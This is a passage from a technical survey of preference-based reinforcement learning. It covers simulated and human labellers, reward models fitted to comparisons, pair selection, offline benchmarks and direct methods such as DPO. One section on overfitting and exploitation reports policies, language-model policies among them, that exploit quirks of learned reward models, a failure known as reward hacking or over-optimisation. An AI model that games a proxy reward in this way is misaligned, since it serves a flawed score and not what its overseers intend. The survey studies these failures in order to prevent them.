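Disagreement can also have causes other than carelessness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the effects of training and question wording, and they cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. They conclude that labels are better understood as survey answers than as readings of a fixed preference.

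### Scripted teachers and B-Pref

A *scripted teacher* is a program that reads the hidden reward of each step, adds up the rewards in each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. It makes no mistakes by the standard of that reward, however many labels it gives. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around imperfect simulated teachers because evaluating every new algorithm with real people would take too long.

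Their program handles a pair of segments in a fixed order. It first discards the pair if neither segment's return reaches a threshold δ_skip, as a person might when both clips show nothing useful. If the returns differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws a winner from a Bradley–Terry model:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(β(S₁ − S₂)), with S = Σ γ^(L−t) r(sₜ, aₜ)

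Here L is the number of steps in the segment and t runs from 1 to L. β sets how reliable the teacher is, from random answers with equal odds at 0 to no errors at infinity. Finally, the program reverses the answer with probability ε. The benchmark has six standard teachers, five of which differ from the perfect one in a single respect.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite | Always picks the higher return |
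| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the pair |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Declares a tie when returns are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the segment |

The last teacher, called myopic, gives less weight to earlier rewards in a segment, like a viewer who mostly remembers how a clip ended. The name is a little misleading, since a short-sighted planner neglects the future. Suppose one 11-step segment earns a reward of 2 on its first step and another earns 1 on its last. The perfect teacher prefers the first segment. The myopic teacher multiplies the early reward by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which reduces it to about 0.7, so it prefers the second.

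Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which both fit a reward to comparisons and then train a policy on it. They used two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs helped more than perfect labels did. When two segments are nearly equal, a forced choice between them is correct by the hidden reward but trains the learner on a difference that hardly matters.

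Later work confirms that even a modest share of wrong labels can greatly reduce performance. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) made 10% of a scripted teacher's answers wrong, and their method's success rate fell sharply on tasks where the robot had to lock a door or press a handle. Rajaram and colleagues added errors to 10%, 20% or 40% of a set of human labels. With 20% added errors, some existing methods performed up to 73% worse on particular datasets than with none. Their own method pools all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour that resembles the pool, so each comparison has little influence. Its performance held steady up to 20%, but every method got worse at 40%. The true error rates were presumably higher, since the original human labels would have contained mistakes too.

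### What scripted teachers cannot show about people

B-Pref can show that an algorithm fails when 10% of labels are wrong, but not whether people get 10% wrong or which labels they get wrong. Mu and colleagues object that the Mistake teacher flips easy and hard pairs equally often, whereas people mostly fail on hard ones. Their own teacher answers at random when the returns of the two underlying trajectories are close, and correctly otherwise. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) similarly criticise earlier work because most of its simulated errors are unrelated to what the labeller sees. They propose errors that depend on the trajectories' features, their similarity, or the margin between them.

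The pattern of errors matters because many algorithms select the pairs that people find hardest. A common approach is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. The logistic curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, with a slope of 0.25 there and about 0.007 at a gap of 5. The same uncertainty about returns therefore produces nearly 40 times as much disagreement about a pair with equal scores as about one with a gap of 5. Mu and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that this method favours segments that people struggle to tell apart. In the B-Pref experiments, the method worked well even though it drew more ties from the Equal teacher. A person who felt obliged to choose might have answered many of those pairs at random.

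Ni and colleagues tried to make pairs easier for people to compare by choosing segments with plenty of movement in clearly different directions. Their best version, which also used their method for guiding exploration, succeeded 97% of the time on average across six robot tasks, compared with 70% for the best competing method. But the labels came from a script that always preferred the segment with the higher reward, so a pair's difficulty for people had no effect on its labels. The experiment shows that the chosen pairs are informative or that the exploration method helps, but it does not show that people would label these pairs more accurately.

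A script can also use information that a viewer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large joint torques from the standard rewards for their robot tasks, because people couldn't have judged torques from a video. People may also apply standards that the reward captures poorly. When the task was to make a four-legged robot called Ant move, the researchers asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright, and it learned better from their labels than from the script's. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's score.

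On the other robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer synthetic labels. The human results come from a single run per task, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robots.

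Metcalf and colleagues ran a fuller comparison, with 10 training runs for each condition. They measured success as a share of the return of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward. People and the program labelled the same clips in the first round, while the clips in later rounds showed whatever each agent had learned to do.

| Task | Crowd label matched program, first round | Success after first round (crowd / program) | Success after last round (crowd / program) |
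|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

People's labels produced better policies at first, even though they differed from the program's labels more than a quarter of the time on standing and over 40% of the time on running. Many of these differences were probably ties. The program declared no ties in the first round, whereas the crowd declared some on every task, and Metcalf and colleagues suspect that the crowd's ties helped. After the last round, the program's labels had produced better policies on all three tasks. The researchers' explanation is that people can tell which flailing movements are promising, but can't guide a walker that is already close to the target. The policy that the crowd trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground.

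People agreed with each other more in the late rounds than in the early ones, which complicates this reading. They may have shared a standard for good standing that was looser than the hidden reward, or different from it. The measure of success can't show whether they did, because it uses the same reward that generated the program's labels and so favours the program. High agreement was also not a reliable sign of good labels. On walking, the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave a success of 0.56, against 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random.

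Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are a reasonable substitute for human labels during development, except in the last stage of training. Their study covers one simulated body and one family of algorithms, and it uses majority votes of 50 people, which few projects could afford. Labels from a less closely managed crowd may be harder to use. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which relies on synthetic labels for its main experiments, suggests that crowd labels may mix several preferences that a model of a single judge can't capture.

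### AI models as labellers

A language model can compare two courses of behaviour described in text. The prompt typically states the goal, gives the two descriptions and lists the permitted answers, and a program then converts the reply into a label. In an early example, *Motif* (Klissarov and colleagues, 2023), a language model read pairs of short captions of events in the video game NetHack and chose the more desirable one. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and used it to train an agent. A vision-language model can compare images instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), pairwise comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, for AI models as well as people.

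Dong and colleagues ran a small test of labelling accuracy in Darkroom, a 10×10 grid in which the agent earns 1 for every step it spends on a goal square. They gave each model two trajectories as lists of grid positions and asked which was better. Four open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did poorly, mainly because they miscounted how often the goal appeared in the lists, but the researchers give no error rates for them. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, received the same prompt and could also run code. Its answers matched the hidden reward on all 100 randomly sampled pairs. In a sample response, ChatGPT uses a few lines of Python to count 68 visits to the goal in one trajectory and 71 in the other, then picks the second.

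A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. GPT-4.1 also differed from the Qwen models in general ability and could use code to count, so the test can't show which of these explains the difference in results, although the kind of errors the Qwen models made suggests it was the code. All of these models are now old, and their trouble with counting is weak evidence about current ones.

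The larger limitation is that the prompt gave GPT-4.1 the goal's position, the reward rule, a worked example and instructions for ranking the trajectories. This left only arithmetic, which a scripted teacher can do in one line of code. GPT-4.1 therefore showed that it could apply a known reward, but it did not have to judge behaviour that nobody had scored. In Darkroom, anyone who can write this prompt can also write the reward. AI labels would be more valuable in tasks where the goal is easy to describe but hard to compute, such as folding a shirt neatly, where the model would have to recognise good behaviour without a reward rule.

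One instruction did go beyond the reward. If neither trajectory reached the goal, the model was to prefer the one more likely to score well if the game continued, such as the one that ended nearer the goal. Both have a hidden return of zero, so a script that compares returns would label them a tie. This instruction moves the labels from partial return towards bootstrapped return. A prompt can therefore determine what a preference means, much as the wording of a question can with people.

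Dong and colleagues suggest that AI models could also supply per-step preferences cheaply, but their test covers only whole trajectories and doesn't show how AI labellers fail on harder tasks. Li and colleagues treat language-model noise as a separate category among their simulated errors. This seems sensible because a model may misread a certain kind of scene every time. Asking it again would then not average out the error, though it might for a tired person who pressed the wrong button.

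## Fitting a reward to comparisons, then training a policy on it

The most common way to use preference labels has two stages. The learner first fits a reward model, which assigns a number to each state and action, so that its numbers reproduce the labels. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise those numbers. A few hundred labels can guide millions of training steps because the reward model can score behaviour that no judge has seen. But errors in the reward model also affect what the policy learns.

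### How one label becomes many rewards

An online learner repeats five steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the program stores its trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments from the trajectories and selects pairs of them.
3. A judge labels each pair.
4. The learner adjusts the reward model r̂ to fit all the labels so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using r̂ as the reward.

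An offline learner fits r̂ once, writes the predicted reward next to every recorded step, and trains a policy on the result.

Step 4 usually assumes that labels follow partial return. The model's score for a segment is Ŝ = Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ), and its predicted probability that segment 1 wins is P̂ = logistic(Ŝ₁ − Ŝ₂). The learner then minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −[μ log P̂ + (1 − μ) log(1 − P̂)]

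where μ is 1 if segment 1 won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie.

Because Ŝ is a plain sum, the loss treats all the steps in a segment alike. If segment 1 won, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward is −(1 − P̂) for every step in segment 1 and +(1 − P̂) for every step in segment 2. Take two segments of 25 different steps each, with all rewards starting at 0, so that P̂ is 0.5. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the reward of each step in the winner by 0.05 and lowers that of each step in the loser by the same amount. These small changes add up to a gap of 2.5 between the two sums, which raises P̂ to 0.92.

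A reward model that splits credit equally among the steps of a segment is usually wrong, and only further comparisons can correct it. Suppose a robot can walk, wave or stand still, and only walking earns a reward, 1 per step. A segment with five steps of walking and five of waving beats ten steps of standing still. A model that gives walking 1 and waving 0 fits this label, but so does one that gives each of them 0.5, and a policy trained on the second model might wave forever. If the judge then declares a tie between ten steps of waving and ten of standing still, waving must be worth the same as standing still, so the preference in the first comparison must have come from walking. More pairs like the first would not have shown this. With K kinds of step and segments of equal length, the learner needs at least K − 1 comparisons that each add new information, and even then it learns the rewards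 only up to a constant.

In a task with continuous states, almost every step is new, so the method relies on a neural network to give similar rewards to similar steps. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the network can generalise wrongly.

### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Akrour and colleagues had worked on small problems, using scoring functions built from hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues fitted deep networks instead, and trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Human raters supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game.

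With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward made learning easier by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the games, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. On Q*bert, the agent trained with human labels failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

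The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 labels to keep level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave these labels themselves and judged the results by watching.

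Many standard tasks end the episode when the robot falls, which reveals that falling is bad even to a learner that never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward. They also shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, because comparisons don't determine what constant to add to them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also tested training the reward model to predict each segment's true total reward instead of comparisons between segments. This gives the model more information, but it worked much worse on the robotics tasks. The paper attributes this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where rewards were clipped, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

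### Letting rewards depend on history

The plain sum assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that a judge weighs all steps equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. Their score for a segment is

S = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

where r̂ₜ depends on all the steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads the segment in order and produces r̂ₜ at each step. A further layer compares every step with every other and derives the weights, which add up to 1. The policy is later trained on r̂ₜ alone, so the weights only help the model assign credit while it is fitting the labels.

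The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and trained policies offline. They compared their model with a standard per-step model and with an LSTM, an older network that also reads history but doesn't weight the steps. Each score below is an average over four datasets. The robot arm scores are success rates, and the scores for the other tasks are on a scale where 100 is an expert's performance.

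| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain in the maze is large. On the hopping and walking robots, most of the gain comes from one dataset, where the per-step model scored 12 and the Preference Transformer scored 85. The LSTM's weak results suggest that access to history is not enough, but they don't show that the weights made the difference, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

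A double backflip shows more clearly why a reward may need to depend on past states. Kim and colleagues taught a robot to do one with 300 labels. A reward based only on the current state can't count rotations, and a policy trained on such a reward failed to learn the trick.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are scarce, the learner should request them for the pairs most likely to change its reward estimate. *Disagreement* is the usual measure. If a fraction p of several reward models predicts that the first segment will win, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the models split evenly. *Information gain* also accounts for each model's uncertainty, by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. If two models give the first segment a 90% and a 10% chance of winning, the information gain is about 0.53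 bits. If both give it a 50% chance, the gain is zero, because the models agree that either segment is equally likely to win.

The evidence for these measures is mixed. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which three models disagreed most and found that this was worse than picking at random on some tasks. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), disagreement scored higher than random choice on four of five offline tasks, for example 94 to 78 in a simple maze, but lower on a traffic task, 89 to 110. A score of 100 is the result with the true reward, and each score is an average of only three runs.

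A set of reward models is also useful only if its members differ. Driss and colleagues found that models trained on the same labels soon become very similar, and so do the policies that maximise them. The judge then sees pairs of nearly identical behaviour. To fix this, they train several policies on one shared reward, with a bonus for visiting states from which a classifier can tell which policy is acting. A policy receives the bonus only while its predicted return stays close to that of a reference policy that ignores the bonus.

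Two recent methods select which pairs to compare and also search for better behaviour to include in them. Both used scripted teachers on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

Ni and colleagues' program measures how spread out the gripper's positions are within each segment, keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, and from these selects the pairs whose main directions differ most. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that are common in the labelled segments but rare in its recent experience. Their method averaged 97% success across six tasks, using 250 labels on four and 1,000 on the other two, while the method they had built on reached 54%. When turning a door lock, their method reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Choosing pairs and guiding exploration each helped separately, though which helped more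 depended on the task.

In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions as well as the reward. Before each action, it simulates many possible action sequences and picks one that scores highly on predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the effects of the actions and the longer-term value. To choose pairs for labelling, it scores each pair by adding the models' average probability that the first segment wins to the spread of their predictions. This score doesn't measure uncertainty alone, because a pair scores 1 both when every model gives the first segment a probability of 1 and when half the models give it 1 and the other half give it 0.

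The budget ranged from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Success averaged over all of training, which is higher when learning is faster, was 76% across ten tasks. It was 63% for a version without any of the bonuses and 61% to 62% for two earlier methods. Changing only the selection of pairs to a non-optimistic method reduced the average to 69%, losing about half of the gain over the version without bonuses. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward barely changed the average.

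Nabail and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Ni and colleagues, and the two studies measure success differently, so the results don't show which method is better. Nabail's team used more labels on every task the two studies share.

### Overfitting and exploitation

A neural network can fit a few hundred labels in many ways, most of them wrong. The logistic loss makes this worse because a model that already ranks every labelled pair correctly can still reduce the loss by scaling up its rewards. A reward gap of 5 between two segments gives a loss of 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. Rajaram and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry reward models can overfit to the rankings of particular pairs, especially when labels are noisy or the segments are similar.

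*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a small gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. The learner compared trajectories from a reference policy, which visited only three of the tomato squares, with trajectories from its own policy. The reference usually won, so the standard loss kept raising the reward for whatever the reference did. The learner overvalued those actions and stopped exploring alternatives that might have been better. To fix this, the paper adds terms to the loss that favour lowering a reward where the model has ranked a pair wrongly, rather than raising rewards elsewhere.

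Christiano and colleagues limited overfitting by holding back some of the labels and penalising large network weights until the loss on the held-back labels was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the rest. Their assumption that 10% of answers are random also helps, because it limits the loss from any one label to about 3. Without it, a wrong label on a pair with a gap of 20 adds a loss of 20, and the network may distort many rewards to reduce that loss.

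Even a reward model that predicts new labels well can fail once a policy starts to maximise it, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*. If 500 plans are equally good but the model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring plan will look about 3 points better than it is. A policy searches over far more than 500 plans, and it can reach states that appear in no labelled segment, where the errors may be much larger.

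In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, and their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the labels all came from early play. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this, because the judge saw what the policy was currently doing and could rate it lower.

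Gao and colleagues later measured the effect in language models. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with another that had played no part in the training. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model, and too much optimisation eventually worsens performance on the true objective. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports the same problem in control, for planners that sample many action sequences and execute the one with the highest predicted reward. *CriticHack* (2026) finds it in robot rewards computed from images, and warns that low prediction error or good ranking accuracy on fixed data does not guarantee a good policy. The reward model in that study was weak on the cases that training made more common.

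Nabail and colleagues tried a more cautious approach on policies that had already been trained, penalising uncertainty instead of rewarding it. Success fell on all four tasks, and on opening a drawer it fell from 78% to 31%. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for deciding what to explore but poor at indicating risk.

### Benchmarks that can be solved with the wrong reward

An offline learner can't get new labels when its policy drifts into unfamiliar states. Most offline algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, which means they assume bad outcomes wherever the data are sparse. Pessimism limits over-optimisation, but on some datasets it also lets a learner do well whatever reward it receives, which casts doubt on many reported successes.

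Shin and colleagues tested this on 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. The results below are for the AWR algorithm. Scores are comparable within a row but not between tasks.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
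| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Half-cheetah, expert policy | 468 | 511 | 493 |

Only 5 of the 17 datasets met the researchers' criterion for a substantial loss of performance. The reward mattered most in the mazes, where the recorded agent had travelled between random points and the data alone did not show the goal. Some of the other results probably reflect AWR more than the data. Even with the true reward, AWR scored far lower when trained on the expert's half-cheetah data than on the mediocre policy's, so it was evidently using the expert's data poorly.

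Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They tried zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets of a hopping robot, policies trained on these rewards often beat both the policy that had collected the data and a direct imitation of it. In a few cases they also beat policies trained on the true reward.

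Li and colleagues explain this by combining pessimism with the way people collect data. For example, in a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the recording might stop as soon as the agent touches lava, and the trajectories that reach the key are the longest in the data. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording, so it prefers behaviour that keeps it within the data for as long as possible, which leads it to the key. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises the reward it is given subject to staying within the data, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is good.

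The effect disappears when a policy can stay within the data and still behave either well or badly. Every recorded half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Policies trained on wrong rewards also did worse than those trained on the true reward when the data came from a mixture of hopping or walking policies.

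A high score after offline preference learning is therefore weak evidence that the learner has recovered what the judge wanted, unless a wrong reward gives a clearly lower score on the same data with the same algorithm. In Kim and colleagues' results on one walking dataset, the true reward and all three fitted models scored between 108 and 110, so scores on that dataset don't distinguish good reward models from bad ones. In the mazes, the per-step model scored far below the true reward. This shows that a poor reward lowers the score there, which makes the Preference Transformer's advantage more convincing.

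Some later studies include this check. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each of its datasets with zero, random and reversed rewards, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets chosen because random and constant rewards fail on them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports the scores for zero and true rewards alongside its own method's.

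Another solution is to ask for behaviour that the data don't contain. Shin and colleagues had recordings of an agent moving between random points in an open area, but no recording showed a complete lap. In a small study, all six participants taught the agent to circle the area anticlockwise by comparing short segments. The policy had to join pieces of different recordings, and the information about which pieces to join could only have come from the participants' labels.

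## Training a policy on comparisons without a reward model

Several methods train a policy without first fitting a reward model, by adjusting the policy's action probabilities to fit the preference labels directly. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for fine-tuning language models. DPO's central step is exact when each label compares two actions in the same state. Comparisons of longer action sequences require further assumptions, and the methods differ mainly in which assumptions they make.

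### From a score to a policy and back

Take a single state in which each action a has a score f(a), and a reference policy μ that gives every action some probability. The learner wants a policy π with a high average score that stays close to μ, so it maximises

Σ π(a) f(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a) / μ(a))

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of π from μ. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and α sets how heavily it counts. To find the best policy, define

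π*(a) = μ(a) exp(f(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ μ(b) exp(f(b)/α)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

f(a) = α log(π*(a) / μ(a)) + α log Z

Substituting this into the learner's objective gives α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π*(a)). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts α times the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero only when π = π*, so the objective is highest there. For example, if μ gives two actions equal probability, their scores are 0 and 1, and α is 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring action 73% of the time. If α is 0.5, the penalty is weaker and the figure rises to 88%.

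A Bradley–Terry judge who compares two actions by their scores prefers a to b with probability

logistic(f(a) − f(b)) = logistic(α log(π*(a) / μ(a)) − α log(π*(b) / μ(b)))

Both scores contain the same α log Z, which cancels. This makes the method practical, because computing Z would require a sum over all possible actions. In a language model, the state is a prompt, an action is an entire reply, and μ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. Training on each label then raises the probability of the winning reply relative to μ and lowers that of the losing reply.

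The penalty for diverging from μ only works if the labels sometimes conflict. If a beats b in every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of b approaches zero, whatever the value of α. This often happens when each pair has only one label, and a policy trained too long on such data can become nearly deterministic.

### The terms that do not cancel

Over many steps, the learner pays the penalty at each step. The score of an action is then Q*(s, a), the expected return after taking it, minus later penalties. The normalising constant in state s is exp(V*(s)/α), where V* is the state's value under the same penalised objective. The formula for the score therefore becomes

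α log(π*(a|s) / μ(a|s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The log-ratio is an advantage, not a reward. If transitions involve no chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel over a segment, as they do for regret, which leaves

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) = α Σ log(π*(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)) + V*(s₀) − V*(s_L)

For two whole trajectories from the same starting state, V*(s₀) cancels and the value at the end of the episode is zero. If the judge compares returns, the learner can then model the labels with the log-ratios alone. V*(s₀) remains if the starting states differ, and V*(s_L) remains if the segments stop before the end of the episode. The learner doesn't know these values, and estimating them would require much of the reinforcement learning that the method was meant to avoid.

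Random transitions add a luck term at each step, equal to the value of the actual next state minus the expected value of the next state. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in ten, so buying gains 9 on average. A judge who compares outcomes nearly always prefers a winning purchase to not playing, and prefers a losing one 27% of the time. The judge therefore prefers buying in 34% of comparisons (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27). With α = 1 and a reference policy that buys half the time, the DPO loss leads to a policy that buys 34% of the time, although the best policy under the penalised objective would almost always buy. A reward model could instead credit the prize to the state in which the ticket wins, and reinforcement learning would then average over luck. Even then, the labels would give little information about the size of the prize, because the judge nearly always prefers a win.

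### Contrastive preference learning

The leftover terms disappear if the judge scores advantages in the first place. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that labels follow regret. A segment's score is then the sum of its optimal advantages, which equals the sum of the log-ratios exactly, wherever the segments start and whatever part luck played. Their main version drops the reference policy, which is the same as using a uniform one. Its loss for a comparison is

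loss = −log logistic(α Σ₊ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − α Σ₋ log π(aₜ|sₜ))

where the first sum runs over the winning segment and the second over the losing one. (The general formula also discounts later steps.) With one-step segments that share a state, and with the reference policy put back, this is DPO. In the robot experiments, where actions are continuous, log π is minus the squared distance between the recorded action and the one that the policy would have chosen. Training thus moves the policy's choices towards the actions in winning segments and away from those in losing ones.

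Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited regret labels, the method learns the optimal policy for the judge's reward under the penalised objective. The method avoids the arbitrary constant found in reward models and fitted advantages, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. They also prove that with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This guarantee is weak, since any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward α log π.

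With limited data, many policies can have the same loss. In an example from the paper, a state has three actions, but the labels compare only the first two, which win equally often. A policy that gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the learner may settle on a policy that favours an action nobody has judged. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the losing segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43. The researchers also train the policy to imitate the recorded behaviour before training it on preferences.

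They tested the method offline on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They took recordings of policies with success rates from 16% to 60% and cut them into 64-step segments. A program labelled pairs of segments by estimated regret, using the value function of an agent trained on the hidden reward until it always succeeded. The "sparse" data had 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. The "dense" data contained a full ranking of 2,500 segments, which implies about 3.1 million comparisons. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures below are success rates averaged over the six tasks.

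| Input and labels | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state, dense | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| Camera images, dense | 53% | 61% | 65% |
| Robot state, sparse | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| Camera images, sparse | 54% | 65% | 65% |

Contrastive preference learning had a clear advantage over using a reward model with dense labels and state input, but no advantage with sparse labels and images. On images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and needed less than a quarter as many parameters, because it learns only a policy, while P-IQL also learns a reward and two value functions. Each performance result is the peak of a learning curve averaged over three or four runs, which assumes that a user would know when to stop training.

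These labels were hard to produce, even though they were designed to match the method's central assumption. Hejna and colleagues computed regret from the fully trained agent in several ways that agree in theory, but the resulting labels differed noticeably. Cho and colleagues suspect that the hidden reward can be exploited, because when they ran their method on the same six tasks, it earned the highest return at opening a door but succeeded relatively rarely. Dropping the reward model doesn't guarantee good results either. *PAWS* (2026) reports success rates of only 9% to 17% on Hejna and colleagues' versions of the tasks for DPPO, an earlier method that also trains a policy directly on preferences.

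In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. They trained contrastive preference learning on people's overall preferences, which covered both progress and safety. Evaluators who didn't know which method they were watching judged 77% of its behaviour safe, compared with 63% for a method that first fitted models of reward and safety cost. Their extension of contrastive preference learning, which adds separate safe-or-unsafe labels to the loss, reached 85%. The evaluation used only 10 trajectories per method over three training runs, and only contrastive preference learning was trained on the overall preferences, so the loss may not explain the differences.

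### Scoring behaviour by its likelihood

The Dual-Feedback Actor, or DFA, uses nearly the same loss but starts from a different assumption about the labels. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, predict a per-step preference directly from the current policy:

P(a preferred to b in s) = π(a|s)^α / (π(a|s)^α + π(b|s)^α)

If the policy picks action a 80% of the time and action b 20%, the predicted preference for a is 0.8 when α is 1 and 0.67 when α is 0.5. For trajectories, the formula uses the product of the policy's action probabilities along each trajectory. Taking logarithms gives the contrastive loss without its discounting or its correction for unseen actions.

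The main theorem concerns per-step labels. It assumes that a Bradley–Terry judge compares actions by βQ*(s, a), where β is the judge's reliability and Q* includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, and that all pairs of actions are equally likely to be compared. The loss then has a single minimum, at which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)/α). *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, would reach the same policy from the rewards if its weight on randomness were α/β. The result holds with random transitions because Q* already averages over their outcomes. However, the judge must know how good each action is in the long run, which is the hard part of the problem.

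Khorasani and colleagues extend the argument to trajectories by assuming that the judge compares returns. Their proof that the two versions agree leaves out the value of the starting state and assumes deterministic transitions. In general, the starting-state values and the terms from random transitions do not cancel, so the extension is sound only when the trajectories share a starting state and transitions are deterministic.

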